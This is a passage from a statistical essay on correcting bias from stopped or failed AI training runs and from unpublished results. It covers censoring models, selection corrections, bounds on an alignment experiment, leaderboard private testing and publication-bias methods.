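| Trimming bounds | The number of launches in each group | A technique that changes the chance of finishing in one direction only |

### Runs that stopped at a known limit

Suppose a laboratory measures how long each run takes to reach a target accuracy, and stops any run that hasn't reached it by time κ. For a stopped run, it knows only that the time would have been longer than κ. The economist James Tobin published a method for such data in 1958, now called the Tobit model. It assumes that the times follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and finds the values of μ and σ that make the whole record most probable. A finished run with time y contributes

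φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ

to that probability, and a stopped run contributes

1 − Φ((κ − μ)/σ)

which is the chance of a time above κ. The mean μ can depend on the run's settings.

If half of the runs hit the limit κ, counting them as finishing at κ gives an average that is 0.40σ too low, half the error from leaving them out. With enough runs, the Tobit estimate removes the error, provided the distribution is normal.

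A laboratory that deleted its stopped runs without counting them can use truncated regression, which reverses the truncation formula given earlier by dividing each finished run's likelihood contribution by Φ((κ − μ)/σ), the chance of finishing. The method estimates the number of missing runs from the shape of the remaining distribution, so it is more sensitive to the assumption of normality.

For final losses, the limit changes direction and becomes an upper one. A healthy loss curve keeps falling, so a run stopped at 2.8 nats would probably have ended below 2.8, and it contributes Φ((2.8 − μ)/σ) to the likelihood. A run that was already diverging has no upper limit, so the researcher needs to know why each run ended.

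Automatic searches for good settings use this approach. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Bayesian Optimization With Censored Response Data*, tuned programs that solve logic and optimization problems. Their system stopped a trial once it had taken somewhat longer than the best settings found so far. It then filled in the missing time with random draws from the predicted distribution above the stopping point, refitted its model and repeated the process. Filling in the average instead would have made the model too confident. On all seven sets of problems, the system found faster settings than a version without early stopping, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Part of the gain came from the time saved, but the model's predictions were also more accurate than when the researchers dropped the stopped trials or treated them as finished.

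Eggensperger, Haase and colleagues built the Tobit formula into a neural network that predicts how well settings will work (*Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations*, 2020). They tested it on artificial functions with known true values. The table shows the typical prediction error on one of them, the Branin function.

| Treatment of stopped trials | Heavy censoring | Light censoring |
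|---|---|---|
| Counted as finished at the limit | 62.6 | 24.6 |
| Dropped | 33.6 | 15.1 |
| Filled in repeatedly | 31.5 | 14.0 |
| Tobit | 28.6 | 8.2 |

On two of the other three functions, dropping the stopped trials worked about as well as the Tobit formula. Dropping them does little harm when enough finished trials remain near the settings of interest.

They also used the method to find settings that train small neural networks quickly, limiting each run to 100 seconds. They counted a diverged run as one that had reached the limit. This is reasonable in a search, because divergence and slowness are both reasons to try other settings. It would be wrong in an estimate of average training time, because a diverged run might never reach the target.

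### Heckman's two-step method

Engineers often stop runs without a fixed limit. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, deals with this by modeling survival as well as the result. Let a run's result be Xβ + σu, where X stands for the settings that affect it. The run survives if Zγ + v is above zero, where Z stands for everything recorded that affects survival. If u and v are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, then

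E[Y | kept] = Xβ + ρσλ(Zγ), where λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

The last term is the bias. Heckman treated it as a variable missing from the regression. The researcher first uses all the launches to estimate how survival depends on Z, which gives a value of λ for every surviving run, and then regresses the survivors' results on X and λ. λ is close to zero for a run that was almost certain to survive and rises as the chance of surviving falls. The truncation formula is the special case ρ = −1, in which a run survives exactly when its loss is low enough.

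If every run has the same chance of surviving, λ is constant, so the bias moves a fitted line up or down without changing its slope. If the chances differ, something that affects only survival can seem to affect the result. Suppose a stabilizing step lets weak runs survive but doesn't change any run's loss. The surviving runs with this step will have a higher average loss than those without it, so the step will look harmful.

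To separate λ from the effect of X, the researcher needs a variable that affects survival but not the result. Otherwise the estimate depends entirely on the slight curve in λ, which is close to a straight line over much of its range. Lee (2008, *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*) faced this problem when studying Job Corps, a US job training program. Wages were missing for people without jobs, and every background variable that predicted employment could also have affected wages.

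Hardware faults end training runs for reasons unrelated to their loss, but Heckman's method can't use them to detect the bias caused by divergence. Suppose a scheduler assigns runs at random to two groups of machines. Faults end 10 percent of runs in the first group and 40 percent in the second. Of the runs without a fault, 20 percent diverge in each group, and these would have had high losses. The shares that finish are 72 and 48 percent, but the survivors' average loss is the same in both groups because the faults removed good and bad runs alike. Heckman's method would therefore find no link between survival and loss, set ρσ to zero and report no bias, even though divergence had removed the worst runs from both groups.

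The method needs a factor that makes weak runs in particular less likely to survive. A laboratory could create one by randomly assigning runs to a strict or a lenient stopping rule. The rule would affect which runs finished, but not the loss each run would have reached if it had finished. The correction would still assume normally distributed errors, which fits mediocre runs better than runs that diverge.

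### Weighting the survivors

Inverse-probability weighting doesn't need normal errors. It comes from survey research, where D. G. Horvitz and D. J. Thompson published the standard estimator in 1952. Let π be the chance that a run with given settings finishes. The estimated average over all n launches is

(1/n) × Σ Y_i/π_i

where the sum covers the finished runs. Suppose a laboratory launches 10 runs at a low learning rate, of which 9 finish with an average loss of 2.5, and 10 at a high rate, of which 3 finish with an average of 2.7. The plain average of the 12 survivors is 2.55. Weighting counts each low-rate survivor as 1.1 runs and each high-rate survivor as 3.3, which gives 2.60.

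The kinds of runs that seldom survive get the largest correction factors, as Dahl points out for research ideas. If only one high-rate run had finished, it would have counted as ten, so a lucky seed could have moved the whole estimate. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* uses weights of this kind to score predictions and shortens the time range it evaluates because the weights become unstable at the edges.

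In this example, weighting also assumes that the seven lost runs at the high learning rate would have averaged 2.7, like the three that finished. A researcher can make this assumption more plausible by using more of the log to calculate π, such as the early part of the loss curve, but this helps only if the log contains whatever links failure to the result.

### Can the logs predict failure?

In the main tests of *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models and other forecasters saw the log from the first 20 percent of a training run, usually with the run's settings, and predicted the rest. The test sets contain 682 real runs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The tests scored only runs that finished, so they couldn't show whether a forecaster would foresee a failure.

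The researchers drew 100 failed runs from a larger set. The failures included reward collapses, jumps in loss without a recovery, and sudden increases in KL divergence, which in reinforcement learning usually measures how far a model has moved from its starting point. The researchers matched each failed run with two healthy ones from the same source. Monitors checked each run at up to four points before the failure, and the researchers set every monitor's threshold to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs.

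| Monitor | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Rule based on loss spikes | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% |
| Rule based on gradient size | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% |
| Decision trees trained on curve statistics | 41% |

Random alarms at the same rate would catch about 20 percent of the failures. A threshold on KL divergence caught 51 percent, and no other monitor caught half. However, the researchers set the KL result aside because they had used KL divergence to label 38 of the 100 failures.

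The language models predicted failures better from logs that ended closer to the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73 percent of the time when the stretch of log it was shown ended 2 percent of the training budget before the failure, and 67 percent of the time when it ended 10 percent before. Guessing would give 50 percent. With only the settings or the first tenth of the run, GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 53 to 56 percent. Weights based on such weak predictions would be nearly equal, so they would hardly change the survivors' average.

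One possible explanation is that failure is close to random, as it seemed to be among the four identical runs of Zhang and colleagues. If failure is unrelated to the loss a run would otherwise have reached, the surviving runs are representative of how all the runs would have finished, and nearly equal weights are correct.

Alternatively, failure may depend on things the log doesn't record, such as the contents of a batch or the state of the attention layers. If these also affect the final loss, the surviving runs are a biased sample, and reweighting them using the log leaves the bias in place. Huang and colleagues give some support for this explanation. In their deliberately damaged model, updates to the attention weights showed a problem while the loss was still falling. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that better warnings may come from the data, gradients and checkpoints.

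Monitors would do badly in either case, so their results can't show whether weighting is safe. A more direct test is to resume a random sample of stopped runs from their checkpoints and compare their final losses with the weighted estimate. This works for runs that an engineer stopped or a fault interrupted, but not for those that can't recover.

The matching also made prediction harder than it might be for a laboratory. Each healthy run came from the same source as its failed partner, so a monitor couldn't use differences in failure rates between projects. The sample left out failures in the first 14 percent of training, and some of those may come from obviously bad settings.

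Settings predict failure much better when they vary widely. For *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small image classifiers with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. They counted a run as a failure if its loss diverged or if it finished below a minimum accuracy. Using the settings and telemetry from the first five of 15 passes over the data, their predictor rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one over 99 percent of the time. The task wasn't trivial, because they chose many settings near the boundary between success and failure.

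Predictions this accurate cause a different problem for weighting, because a setting that almost always fails leaves few or no finished runs to represent it. Naik and colleagues have a final accuracy for the failed runs that reached the end, so those runs need no correction. Weighting is most useful when settings explain many of the failures but some runs still finish at each setting.

### Curves that end early

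Sometimes the question is when runs fail. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, from a 1958 paper by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, gives the share of runs that have not yet failed at time t:

S(t) = Π (1 − d_j/n_j)

The product covers every time up to t at which a run failed. At each of these times, d_j is the number of failures and n_j is the number of runs still going just before that time. A run that stops for another reason counts in n_j only until it stops.

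In a hypothetical set of ten runs scheduled for 20,000 steps, one diverges at step 5,000, three stop at step 8,000 because the budget runs out, and one of the remaining six diverges at step 12,000. The estimated share without a divergence is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75 percent. Dropping the three stopped runs would give 71 percent, and counting them as successes would give 80 percent. The estimate assumes that the three stopped runs were as likely to diverge later as the rest. If an engineer had chosen to stop them because their loss looked unsteady, 75 percent would be too high.

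A Kaplan-Meier curve also can't extend beyond the longest run in the data. Hutter and colleagues give this as their reason for not using such curves in their search, where the slowest trials are the ones that never finish. A record of training runs up to 5,000 GPU-hours therefore gives no estimate for 6,000.

David Cox's 1972 model adds the effect of settings. A run's risk of failing at time t, given that it has survived so far, is

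h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(xβ)

where h₀ is a baseline risk shared by all runs and x stands for the settings. If β is 0.7 for a setting that doubles the learning rate, the doubling multiplies the risk by about two throughout training. A recipe that is dangerous only during the first thousand steps would violate this assumption.

Survival models can look more reliable than they are when many runs are censored, meaning that they stopped before a failure was observed. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* checked whether the probabilities from several such models matched what happened. A standard test rejected one of them, DeepHit, 34 percent of the time on datasets with at most 40 percent of cases censored, but only 13 percent of the time on datasets with at least 80 percent censored. The paper attributes the difference to censoring, which makes poor predictions harder to detect with the test.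 A laboratory that stops most of its runs would have the same difficulty checking a model of its own failures.

Joint models describe the loss curve and the risk of stopping together. Medical statisticians use them when patients whose condition is getting worse are more likely to leave a study, an approach that Michael Wulfsohn and Anastasios Tsiatis set out in 1997. For run i, a simple version is

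Y_i(t) = m_i(t) + error

h_i(t) = h₀(t) × exp(αm_i(t))

where m_i(t) is the smooth curve underneath the noisy loss. If α is positive, runs with a higher underlying loss tend to end sooner. The model uses this link to estimate how the stopped runs would have continued, so an early end counts as evidence that a run was doing badly.

A joint model isn't always necessary. The AI agents in *LLMZero* stopped runs because their scores were low, which biases a simple average of the final scores. But if the agents based their decisions only on logged scores, a good model of the curves, fitted to all the observed data, can predict the missing parts without modeling the decisions. If an engineer's decision to stop a run also depended on unrecorded samples of the model's output, the log contains only part of the reason, and the researcher needs a joint model or some other assumption about the rest.

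The main tests by Zhao and colleagues give some idea of how well the missing part of a curve can be predicted. Compared with repeating the last observed value, the best language model cut the typical error by 70 percent in pretraining and 43 percent in reinforcement learning. On a more varied set of public runs, often with sparse logs, the reduction was 31 percent. All these runs finished, so the predictions may be less accurate for runs that someone had a reason to stop.

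### Bounds for an alignment experiment

A researcher who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the range of answers that the data allow, an approach the economist Charles Manski set out in 1990. Suppose a team starts 20 training runs with an alignment technique and 20 without it. With the technique, 12 runs finish, and the resulting models misbehave 10 percent of the time on average. Without it, 18 finish, and the models misbehave 20 percent of the time. Comparing the finished runs suggests that the technique lowers misbehavior by 10 percentage points.

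The eight lost runs with the technique could have misbehaved anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the time, and so could the two lost runs without it. The average over all 20 runs is therefore

- with the technique, between 0.6 × 10 = 6 percent and 6 + 40 = 46 percent
- without it, between 0.9 × 20 = 18 percent and 18 + 10 = 28 percent

The effect is between 6 − 28 = −22 points and 46 − 18 = +28 points, so the technique could have helped a great deal or made things much worse. This range is 50 points wide, which is the sum of the two failure rates. Launching more runs would narrow it only if a larger share of them finished.

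A rule for filling in missing results gives a single number, which hides this uncertainty. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* suggests replacing each missing result with a mix of the method's average and a poor score, giving the poor score more weight as failures increase. If the poor score is 100 percent misbehavior, the rule would assign the lost runs misbehavior rates of 46 percent with the technique and 28 percent without it. The rule alone would change the technique's estimated effect on misbehavior from a 10-point reduction to a 3.6-point increase.

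Lee narrows the range by adding one assumption, called monotonicity. Here it means that the technique never rescues a run, so every run that finishes with it would also have finished without it. The 60 percent of runs that finish with the technique would then finish either way. In the control group 90 percent finish, so one third of the survivors,

(0.9 − 0.6)/0.9 = 1/3

are runs that the technique would have caused to fail. That is 6 of the 18, but the team doesn't know which six. Lee's method first drops the six that misbehave most and then, in a separate calculation, the six that misbehave least. The true average for the runs that would finish either way must lie between the two results.

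*Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection* (2024) explains that monotonicity makes one of the two averages known, so only the other has to be bounded. In this example, the known average is the one with the technique, 10 percent. The width of the bounds depends on how much the 18 control runs differ from one another.

| Misbehavior in the 18 control runs | Control average after trimming | Effect of the technique |
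|---|---|---|
| 20% in every run | 20% | −10 points |
| 5% in six, 20% in six, 35% in six | 12.5% to 27.5% | −17.5 to −2.5 points |
| 0% in twelve, 60% in six | 0% to 30% | −20 to +10 points |

The last row gives the widest range possible with these averages. In the middle row, the technique reduces misbehavior even in the least favorable case, which we could not conclude from the worst-case bounds.

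These bounds apply only to runs that would finish with or without the technique. They don't cover the 30 percent of launches that the technique caused to fail, which also matter to a laboratory deciding whether to use it. They also leave out sampling error. With 20 runs per group, a 95 percent interval for the share to trim is about 2 to 55 percent, so the true bounds could be much narrower or wider.

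In the Job Corps study, trimming gave much narrower bounds than worst-case assumptions did. Wages were missing for about 54 percent of people 90 weeks after the experiment began, but trimming put the estimated effect on wages between 4.2 and 4.3 percent. Employment in the two groups was nearly equal by then, so there was little to trim. The worst-case bounds Lee reports are −75 to +80 percent.

However, monotonicity can fail, as Semenova (2020) shows in *Better Lee Bounds* for Job Corps, Lee's example. She replaces it with a weaker assumption that allows the program to raise employment for some kinds of people and lower it for others. An alignment technique could have mixed effects too. A penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point might prevent collapse at a high learning rate but stop the model from learning at a low one. The team could calculate separate bounds for each learning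 rate, but 20 runs per group are too few to split among many learning rates.

### Comparing only the cases that both methods finished

If both groups in the alignment experiment used the same 20 seeds, the team could compare only the seeds that finished in both groups, of which there must be between 10 and 12. If there were 12, the log would be consistent with monotonicity, and comparing the pairs without any trimming would give the effect on runs that finish with or without the technique. A seed that finished with the technique but failed without it would count against monotonicity.

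Matching runs by seed works only if a seed affects runs similarly in both groups. In the simulated control task described earlier, the same code and seed led to collapse on one chip but not on another. If sharing a seed has no effect on which runs fail, the matched runs are a random sample of each group's survivors. Their averages would stay near 10 and 20 percent, and the comparison would be as biased as before.

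Datasets are easier to match than seeds, because a dataset is the same for every method. The main findings of *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* held on the datasets that every method had completed, so they probably didn't arise because some methods were tested on easier data. But in eight of the 15 cases where a method ran out of memory, the method was SurvTRACE and the dataset had more than 1,000 variables. Comparing only completed datasets can't show how well SurvTRACE would have done on those eight with enough memory.

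Few researchers restrict their comparisons in this way. Pawel and colleagues could tell how researchers had handled failures in 81 simulation studies. In nine of these, the researchers dropped a repetition for every method when one method failed. In another four, they ran extra repetitions to replace the failed ones, which would leave the bias in place in a training study.

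## Finished runs that were never published

A laboratory that corrects for its failed runs can start from a list of the runs it launched. Readers of published papers have no such list, so they can't tell how many finished experiments were never published. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979.

Much of the filtering happens before researchers submit anything to a journal. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Sungmin Lee, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments, which found that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results. A single program had supported the experiments and kept a record of each one, so the unwritten results could be counted. Published papers can also omit results. *A manifesto for reproducible science* reports that, among published papers from the same program, 40 percent left out at least one experimental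 condition and about 70 percent left out at least one outcome measure.

### How strongly other fields filter results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 percent of 152 ordinary papers and 44 percent of 71 Registered Reports.

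The odds of a positive result were therefore 24 to 1 in the ordinary papers and 0.79 to 1 in the Registered Reports. If unpublished null results explained the whole difference, a positive result would be about 30 times as likely to be published as a null result. But researchers can also turn a null result into a positive one by trying several analyses, and they may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

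In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2017) reached a similar figure with a different method. They used systematic replications in experimental economics and psychology to estimate that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. For studies finding that minimum wages reduce employment, the ratio was about 3. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that researchers published 98 percent of positive antidepressant trials and 48 percent of negative ones, a ratio of about 2. Because these ratios vary from about 2 to over 30, researchers have no standard value to apply to AI training.

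### Machine learning for fluid equations

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every paper that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard numerical method for solving equations of fluid flow. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 (93 percent) claimed that machine learning beat the standard method, and four reported that it did worse.

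Of the 76 papers in which machine learning won, 60 (79 percent) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough neural network with a slow, highly accurate solver, although the solver could also run faster at lower accuracy. Others chose an inefficient solver. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven. In one of the other three, machine learning's advantage fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold.

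They also checked how often papers leave out bad results. Physics-informed neural networks are a popular method that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers on these problems. In a random sample of 60 papers using them, only seven mentioned relative speed anywhere, and five did so in the abstract. Among the 76 papers that claimed a win, 61 put it in the abstract. When the two groups are pooled, 76 of the 136 papers, or 56 percent, claimed to be faster, but a reader who saw only the 83 papers that reported speed would find that claim in 92 percent of them. The pooled figures are only illustrative, because the two groups don't reflect how common each kind of paper is.

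McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence, but not proof, of biased reporting. They started their search from researchers they knew and from papers citing two key articles, so they may have missed obscure work, which could include more negative results.

### What carries over to AI training

The incentives are similar. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) notes that authors are reluctant to report negative results and journals are reluctant to accept them, and that the two are hard to separate. Weak baselines are a problem here too. A team may tune its own technique over dozens of runs but train the baseline once with default settings. Publishing every null result wouldn't fix that comparison, because the flawed result was itself published.

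The statistics from psychology apply less well to AI training runs. A psychology paper usually tests a hypothesis, so its result can be called positive or null, but many scaling-law papers fit a curve without testing one. Selection for publication could then depend on whether the curve looks smooth, or on whether the resulting model is good enough to release.

Commercial secrecy is another reason results go unpublished, and it can hide successes as well as failures. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns that unsuccessful evaluations of commercial systems may stay unpublished. A company that trains language models also has a reason to keep its best techniques from competitors. Suppose a university group and a company each test the same 100 techniques, and 40 work. If the university group publishes all 40 successes and 12 of the 60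 failures, 77 percent of its published results are successes. If the company publishes the same 12 failures but only 10 successes, the figure is 45 percent. Public papers could therefore overstate how well a typical new technique works while understating what the leading laboratories can do.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have partly counted one set of unpublished AI results, from the website Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). Users there compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Developers could test several unreleased versions under code names and list only one of them on the public leaderboard.

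For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues sampled comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 with the separate vision leaderboard included. The researchers could count these versions but couldn't see their scores. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

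The best score is partly luck, as in a large sweep. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. On average, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 2.0 standard errors, or 22 points, above their true level.

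The website's operators disputed the size of the effect. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports them. On the usual scale for such scores, 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so n votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of

(400/ln 10) × 2/√n ≈ 347/√n

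After 3,000 votes, a score's standard error is 6.3 points, and the highest score among 50 identical versions would be about 14 points too high. The simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less reliable. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, and LMArena objects that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary.

New votes also reduce the error. If the site pools all votes equally, adding 9,000 new votes to the original 3,000 cuts the error to a quarter of its size. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test multiple versions and receive the results privately, but the site marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

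LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. That is a fair answer for someone choosing a model to use. But the ranking can mislead someone comparing two developers' training methods, because the best of 27 versions from one company may outrank a single version from a company whose versions are better on average. New votes make the winning version's score accurate, but readers still can't see how the other 26 performed.

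### Null results published a fifth as often

Statisticians try to infer unpublished research results from the published ones. Suppose a training technique lowers loss by 0.010 nats and 1,000 teams test it, each with a standard error of 0.010 nats. A team finds a significant improvement if its estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 0.0196 nats. Every team that finds one publishes, but only a fifth of the others do.

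| Result | Teams | Papers | Average estimated gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant improvement | 169 | 169 | 0.0249 |
| Anything else | 831 | 166 | 0.0070 |

The average gain in the 335 papers is 0.016 nats, 60 percent above the true average of 0.010. About half of the papers show a significant improvement, compared with 17 percent of all the experiments. If readers knew the ratio, they could recover the true average by counting each of the 166 papers without a significant improvement five times.

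A selection model formalizes this. If f(x | θ) is the distribution of estimates x when the true effect is θ, and p(x) is the chance that a team publishes an estimate of x, the published estimates have the distribution

p(x) × f(x | θ) / E[p(X) | θ]

Larry Hedges set out a model of this kind in 1992, and Andrews and Kasy later proved when the data can determine p(x) without an assumption about its shape. One clue is a jump in the number of published estimates at the threshold for significance. In the example, about 26 teams get an estimate within 0.1 standard errors below the threshold, and only five of them publish. Another 24 get an estimate within 0.1 standard errors above it, and all of them publish. A smooth distribution of estimates can't produce a jump from five to 24 on its own.

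Replications can also help estimate how strongly publication favors significant results. Suppose that someone repeats all 335 published experiments and reports every outcome. In about 140 cases only the original will be significant, and in about 28 only the repeat will be. Without selection the two numbers would be about equal, so their ratio implies that significant results were published at five times the rate of non-significant ones.

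Neither method reveals how many experiments are missing. If teams had published half of their significant improvements and a tenth of everything else, the papers would look the same, but 2,000 teams would have done the work instead of 1,000. Andrews and Kasy show that this limit applies to their approach in general, because only relative publication rates affect the distribution of published results.

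### Funnel plots, PET-PEESE and p-curve

A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its standard error. If results don't affect which studies get published, precise studies cluster around the true effect and imprecise ones scatter evenly on both sides. When null results are missing, one side has fewer studies. Egger's test checks for this by measuring whether estimates rise with the standard error. Trim-and-fill removes the most extreme studies on the fuller side until the plot is symmetrical, then restores them and adds their mirror images to represent the missing studies.

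These methods can miss heavy selection. A simulation in *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) removed half of the studies without a significant positive result (118 of all 300 studies), and Egger's test still found no significant asymmetry (p = 0.21). The two methods can also give different results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found significant asymmetry with Egger's test, but trim-and-fill added no studies. The same happened for one of the two outcomes in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated analysis of how well people work with AI.

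PET-PEESE fits a line relating the estimates to their standard errors (PET) or squared standard errors (PEESE), then extends it to a standard error of zero, where selection would have no effect. Suppose another group of teams in the example has a standard error of 0.002. Nearly all of them find a significant improvement, so their papers average the correct 0.010. A PET line through the two groups' averages gives 0.0085 at zero, and PEESE gives 0.0098. Both are closer to the correct value than the 0.016 from the imprecise papers alone. But Andrews and Kasy point out that selection makes the relationship between estimates and standard errors curved, so a straight line generally misses the true average.

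Analysts can also combine several corrections. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, averaged over PET-PEESE and six forms of selection model. It found slight evidence against publication bias and an adjusted effect of 0.50 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.72.

A p-curve uses only significant results, so missing null results don't affect it. If a technique has no effect, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so half are below 0.025. If the technique has a real effect and the studies have a 50 percent chance of detecting it, about 78 percent of significant p-values are below 0.025. The blog Replication Index cautions that this pattern doesn't give the size of the effect, because it can come from strong evidence with few false positives or weak evidence with many false positives.

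### Papers with one seed

All of these corrections need a standard error or a p-value, but AI papers often report a single seed and give neither. An analyst could estimate the standard error from other runs, such as the five repeats of a 300-million-parameter model described earlier, which had a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of √2 × 0.008, or about 0.011 nats, and an improvement would need to exceed 0.022 nats to be significant. But using the same standard error for every paper would put them all at the same height on a funnel plot, and Egger's test and PET-PEESE only work when papers differ in precision.

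Papers with different numbers of seeds would provide some variation in precision, but the largest models usually get the fewest seeds, so their results are the least precise. If a technique works better at scale, the imprecise studies will show larger gains and the plot will look as if null results were missing. Andrews and Kasy's method for published studies has the same weakness, because it assumes that the true effect is unrelated to the standard error.

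The threshold for publication is also less clear in AI. In psychology, a selection model can test for a jump in the chance of publication at p = 0.05, because authors and editors care about that value. An AI team may care more about beating the best published score, which changes every few months. And if companies hide their largest gains, results are missing from both ends of the range, whereas trim-and-fill assumes they are missing from only one.

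Replication may be the most practical of these approaches for small models, since repeating a training run takes code and computing time rather than new participants. It would reveal results that depended on a lucky random seed, but not those that depended on a weak baseline, because the repeat would use the same baseline.

### A correction for published classifiers

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, applied a correction to published results from classifiers that detect brain disorders from scans or speech. These models were much smaller than modern language models. In this literature, reported accuracy falls as the number of patients rises, although more data should improve a properly trained classifier or leave it unchanged.

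They assume that the accuracy measured with n patients is

A + αn^β + w

where A is the accuracy with unlimited data, and α and β are negative, so accuracy rises toward A. The error w has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n, which avoids the need for each paper to report one. Its average is above zero, and also shrinks with √n, because teams that reuse a test set while adjusting their model get inflated scores. A team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a cutoff, which Saidi and colleagues estimate from the lowest accuracies in print. They then fit the curve with truncated regression.

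One of their simulated settings shows how selective publication can reverse a learning curve. True accuracy rises from 65 percent with 20 patients to 77 percent with 1,000. Reusing the test set raises average measured accuracy to 75 and 79 percent, respectively. Suppose teams need 80 percent to publish a study of 20 patients and 75 percent to publish one of 1,000. The published averages would then be 87 and 79 percent, so accuracy would seem to fall as the number of patients increases.

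The results on real papers were mixed. Saidi and colleagues compared their estimates of A with later studies that used many more patients.

| Disorder, detected from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Large later study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84 to 96) | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70 to 81) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80 to 93) | 75% |

The autism study fell below the whole interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that its classifier could be improved, but the correction may also have been too weak. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true limit for real data. The method also assumes that every result above the cutoff is published and none below it is, which is a stricter rule than publishing a fifth of the null results.

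### Would publishing the failures help?

Sungmin Lee argues that leaving failed experiments unpublished used to make economic sense, because finding someone else's failed experiment could cost more than repeating it. Language models can now search records of failed experiments cheaply. Adding failed reactions to a chemistry model's training data improved its predictions, which is some evidence that such records would be useful. Lee proposes testing whether records of failed clinical trials help language models predict the outcomes of other trials, but has not run the experiment.

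Chauhan (2026) warns in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems that read the literature, propose hypotheses and test them could keep rediscovering ideas that had already failed. Chauhan measures the distortion in the literature by subtracting the share of published hypotheses that hold up from the share that papers present as successful. For psychology this is 92 − 36 = 56 percentage points. Chauhan then estimates that searching, summarizing and automated reviewing multiply the distortion by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, or 2.18 in total. These multipliers are rounded guesses based on related studies, not measurements of a working system, so they are better evidence that AI systems increase the distortion than of how much they increase it. An AI agent inside a laboratory could also read that laboratory's own failed runs, if someone had kept them.

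The argument against publishing failures is that most failed runs come from bugs or bad settings and would bury the informative ones. Lee partly agrees, conceding that a computational experiment may fail to converge because of how someone implemented it, and that a flood of careless reports could be worse than none. The proposed remedy is to label each failure as a flawed method, a sound test that found no effect, or a case where nobody can tell which.

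The harm unlabeled bugs would do depends on how many there are. In the example of 1,000 teams, the published average was 0.006 nats too high. Suppose that all 1,000 teams published, along with additional teams whose bugs had reduced their average gain to zero. The full average would be 0.006 nats too low only if there were about 1,500 of these additional teams. Buggy experiments would therefore have to outnumber sound ones by three to two before the full record was as misleading as the filtered one.

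Researchers tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them. A team may search its code until it finds a mistake if its technique loses to the baseline, but it has less reason to check if the technique wins. Excluding runs labeled "bug" can therefore remove more bad results than good ones, even when every label is accurate.

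## Records that would show the missing runs

Nobody can label a failed run if its record is gone. The Marin project tries to prevent such losses by developing its models in public. Its 32-billion-parameter model needed a new architecture partway through training. Marin began at Stanford University in 2024, and a nonprofit called Open Athena now does most of the work, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report from another open AI project.

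### Experiments announced in advance

Marin asks contributors to open a public issue on GitHub before they run an experiment. In it, they describe the change they want to test, the model sizes and the measures of success, and they predict the outcome, which "serves as a preregistration". They then submit the code, the result of a very small trial run and an estimate of the full cost. If reviewers approve, the full experiment goes ahead, and the contributor adds the results to the same issue.

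An abandoned experiment should therefore leave an issue without a result, and outsiders can count such issues. The original prediction can be harder to find. Contributors add a summary to the issue's description when an experiment ends, so a reader may have to check the edit history.

Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* includes null results. Three tests of adding reformatted text late in training produced no major improvement over the control. But someone edits the list by hand, and it covers only experiments with at least one run or report.

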